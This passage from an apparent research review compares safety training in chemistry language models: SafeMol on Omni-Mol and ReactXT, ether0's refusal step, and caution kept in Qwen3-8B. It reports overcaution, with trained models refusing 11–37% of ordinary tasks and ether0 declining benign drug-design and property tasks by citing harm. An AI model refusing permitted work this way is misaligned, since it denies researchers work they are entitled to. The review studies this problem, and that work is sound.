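### The three parts of the method

SafeMol freezes the graph encoder and the language model and trains a few small components around them. The first is Safety-LoRA, a set of added weights trained by imitation on all three groups of examples.

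The second part brings the model's representations of graphs and text closer together. Let $K_{GG}$ be the average similarity among graph vectors, $K_{TT}$ the average among text vectors, and $K_{GT}$ the average between the two kinds. Training reduces

$$L_{\text{MMD}} = K_{GG} + K_{TT} - 2K_{GT}$$

If the first two averages are 0.8 and the third is 0.3, the loss is 1.0. It falls to zero when the third also reaches 0.8, because graph vectors are then as similar to text vectors as they are to each other. This term trains only the projector.

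The third part consists of two classifiers. One predicts whether the molecule is hazardous, and the other predicts whether the request seeks a concrete procedure. They are separate because a request about a hazardous molecule is not always harmful.

The table shows results before and after training. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last measures how closely answers to ordinary tasks overlap with reference answers.

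| Model and input | Attempted harmful requests | Usable harmful procedures | Refused ordinary tasks | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Mol, text | 50 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0 → 15.6 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Omni-Mol, graph | 92 → 2 | 66 → 0 | 0 → 10.7 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| ReactXT, text | 83 → 9 | 27 → 6 | 0.8 → 37.7 | 0.35 → 0.11 |
| ReactXT, graph | 46 → 12 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 35.3 | 0.07 → 0.10 |

Training greatly improved safety but also introduced substantial over-refusal, especially in ReactXT. After training, Omni-Mol refused only 1% of legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of over-refusal as low, but it refused 11% to 16% of ordinary tasks about safe molecules. Like the harmful requests, those tasks call for experimental procedures, so the model may have learned to refuse based more on the request for a procedure than on the hazard.

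Omni-Mol mostly kept its other skills. It retained more than 80% of its original performance on 14 of 16 molecular tasks, but only 37% on predicting one property related to a molecule's surface.

### Which parts mattered

Safety-LoRA alone performed nearly as well as the full method. With it, Omni-Mol attempted none of the harmful requests in either condition, which is slightly safer than with the full method. It refused 18.0% of ordinary tasks in text and 14.8% with graphs, compared with 15.6% and 10.7% for the full method. The test set seems to contain about 120 such tasks, so the other two parts together prevented roughly three refusals in text and five with graphs.

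The paper attributes much of the safety to aligning graphs with text, because removing this alignment raised attempts with graphs from 2% to 16%. But that version still had the classifiers. When the team removed the classifiers and kept the alignment, the results were almost identical to those of Safety-LoRA alone. The alignment therefore seems mainly to offset a loss of safety that the classifiers cause.

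The form of the training data mattered far more. After safety training on text requests alone, Omni-Mol attempted 13% of harmful requests in text but 94% of those with graphs, no better than before the training. Training on graph requests alone cut attempts to 5% with graphs and 1% in text. The drop in text resembles the transfer of refusal from boxes to text, but much of it was indiscriminate, because the model also refused 74.6% of ordinary text tasks.

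### A chemistry model that refuses ordinary work

ether0 was built from a general chat model, Mistral Small, mostly by reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems. The reward for an answer was generally

$$r = r_{\text{format}} \times r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

where each factor is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A refusal contains no correct molecule, so it would earn nothing, and this stage could only discourage refusing. Some 5,700 of the problems were multiple-choice questions about chemical safety, but they rewarded the model for identifying hazards, not for declining. Narayanan and colleagues report that the training also removed the original model's general chat and instruction-following abilities.

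The refusals came from a separate, later step. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) explain in *ether0*, FutureHouse's announcement, that they added safety training because anyone can download the weights. They mainly considered internationally controlled compounds, which the model will "generally" refuse to design. They give no refusal rate in the announcement.

Formont and colleagues came across the side effects while testing ether0 on MolRGen, their benchmark for drug design. In a typical task, the model must propose a molecule that should bind to a given protein and have other properties, such as being easy to make. Docking software and other programs then score the result. ether0 refused in about 11% of its attempts, citing harmful or prohibited substances. After inspecting examples, the team judged the refusals largely unwarranted.

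ether0 refused at least once on 983 of the 1,000 prompts. That sounds far worse than 11%, but it follows from repeated sampling. The main comparison used up to 48 attempts per prompt. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in 48 would be

$$1 - 0.89^{48} \approx 0.996$$

The observed 98.3% is close to this. The refusals were evidently spread over nearly all the prompts rather than concentrated on a few suspicious-looking ones, so ether0 often refused a task on one attempt and accepted it on another.

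ether0 refused more often when asked to predict a property of a given molecule, in about 40% of its answers. Other models also failed to give a number on many of these prompts. Formont and colleagues attribute those failures mostly to a lack of knowledge, whereas ether0 often cited possible harm from the substance. This is possibly because all its training problems had a molecule or a reaction as the answer, while these tasks required a number or a category. Its loss of general instruction-following may also have made its refusals less precise, but nobody has tested either explanation.

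The benchmark has no harmful requests to compare with the ordinary ones, so it can't show how selective ether0's safety training is. If ether0 refuses nearly all requests for controlled compounds, the training is selective, although it also makes the model refuse some ordinary requests. If ether0 refuses requests for controlled compounds only a little more often than ordinary ones, the training adds little protection while causing the same refusals of ordinary requests.

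### Caution that seemed to survive

Wang, Feng and Wei provide limited evidence that a model can still refuse requests after chemistry training. They trained Qwen3-8B to translate between SMILES strings and written descriptions of the molecular graph, then to predict properties and improve molecules. During the later training on written reasoning, they noticed that the model was still cautious about potentially hazardous molecules and sometimes declined to give information about them.

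The paper offers this only as an observation, with no refusal rate, set of harmful requests or comparison with the original Qwen3-8B, so the model could have lost most of its caution and still fit the description. Training changed only small added weights and included no harmful design goals, both of which may have helped preserve that caution. The paper reasonably suggests that the base model's refusals can serve as an additional safeguard, and it also recommends toxicity screening and expert review before any real use.

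### The missing comparison

The measured refusal rates here cover only three molecular models: Omni-Mol, ReactXT and ether0. The rates for Omni-Mol and ReactXT are for written procedures, and those for ether0 are for ordinary tasks. None compares the same harmful request answered once in words and once as a molecule, so these rates can't be used to calculate a refusal gap for molecules.

A researcher could use harmless compounds to test whether refusals learned in text carry over to molecular notation, much as Aerni and colleagues used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in. The researcher would choose a family of safe compounds, train a model in text to refuse questions about them, and then ask it for a member of the family as a SMILES string. Some requests would name the family, and others would only describe its structure. A program could check whether each answer belongs to the family,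 and the researcher could measure over-refusal with matched requests for other safe compounds.
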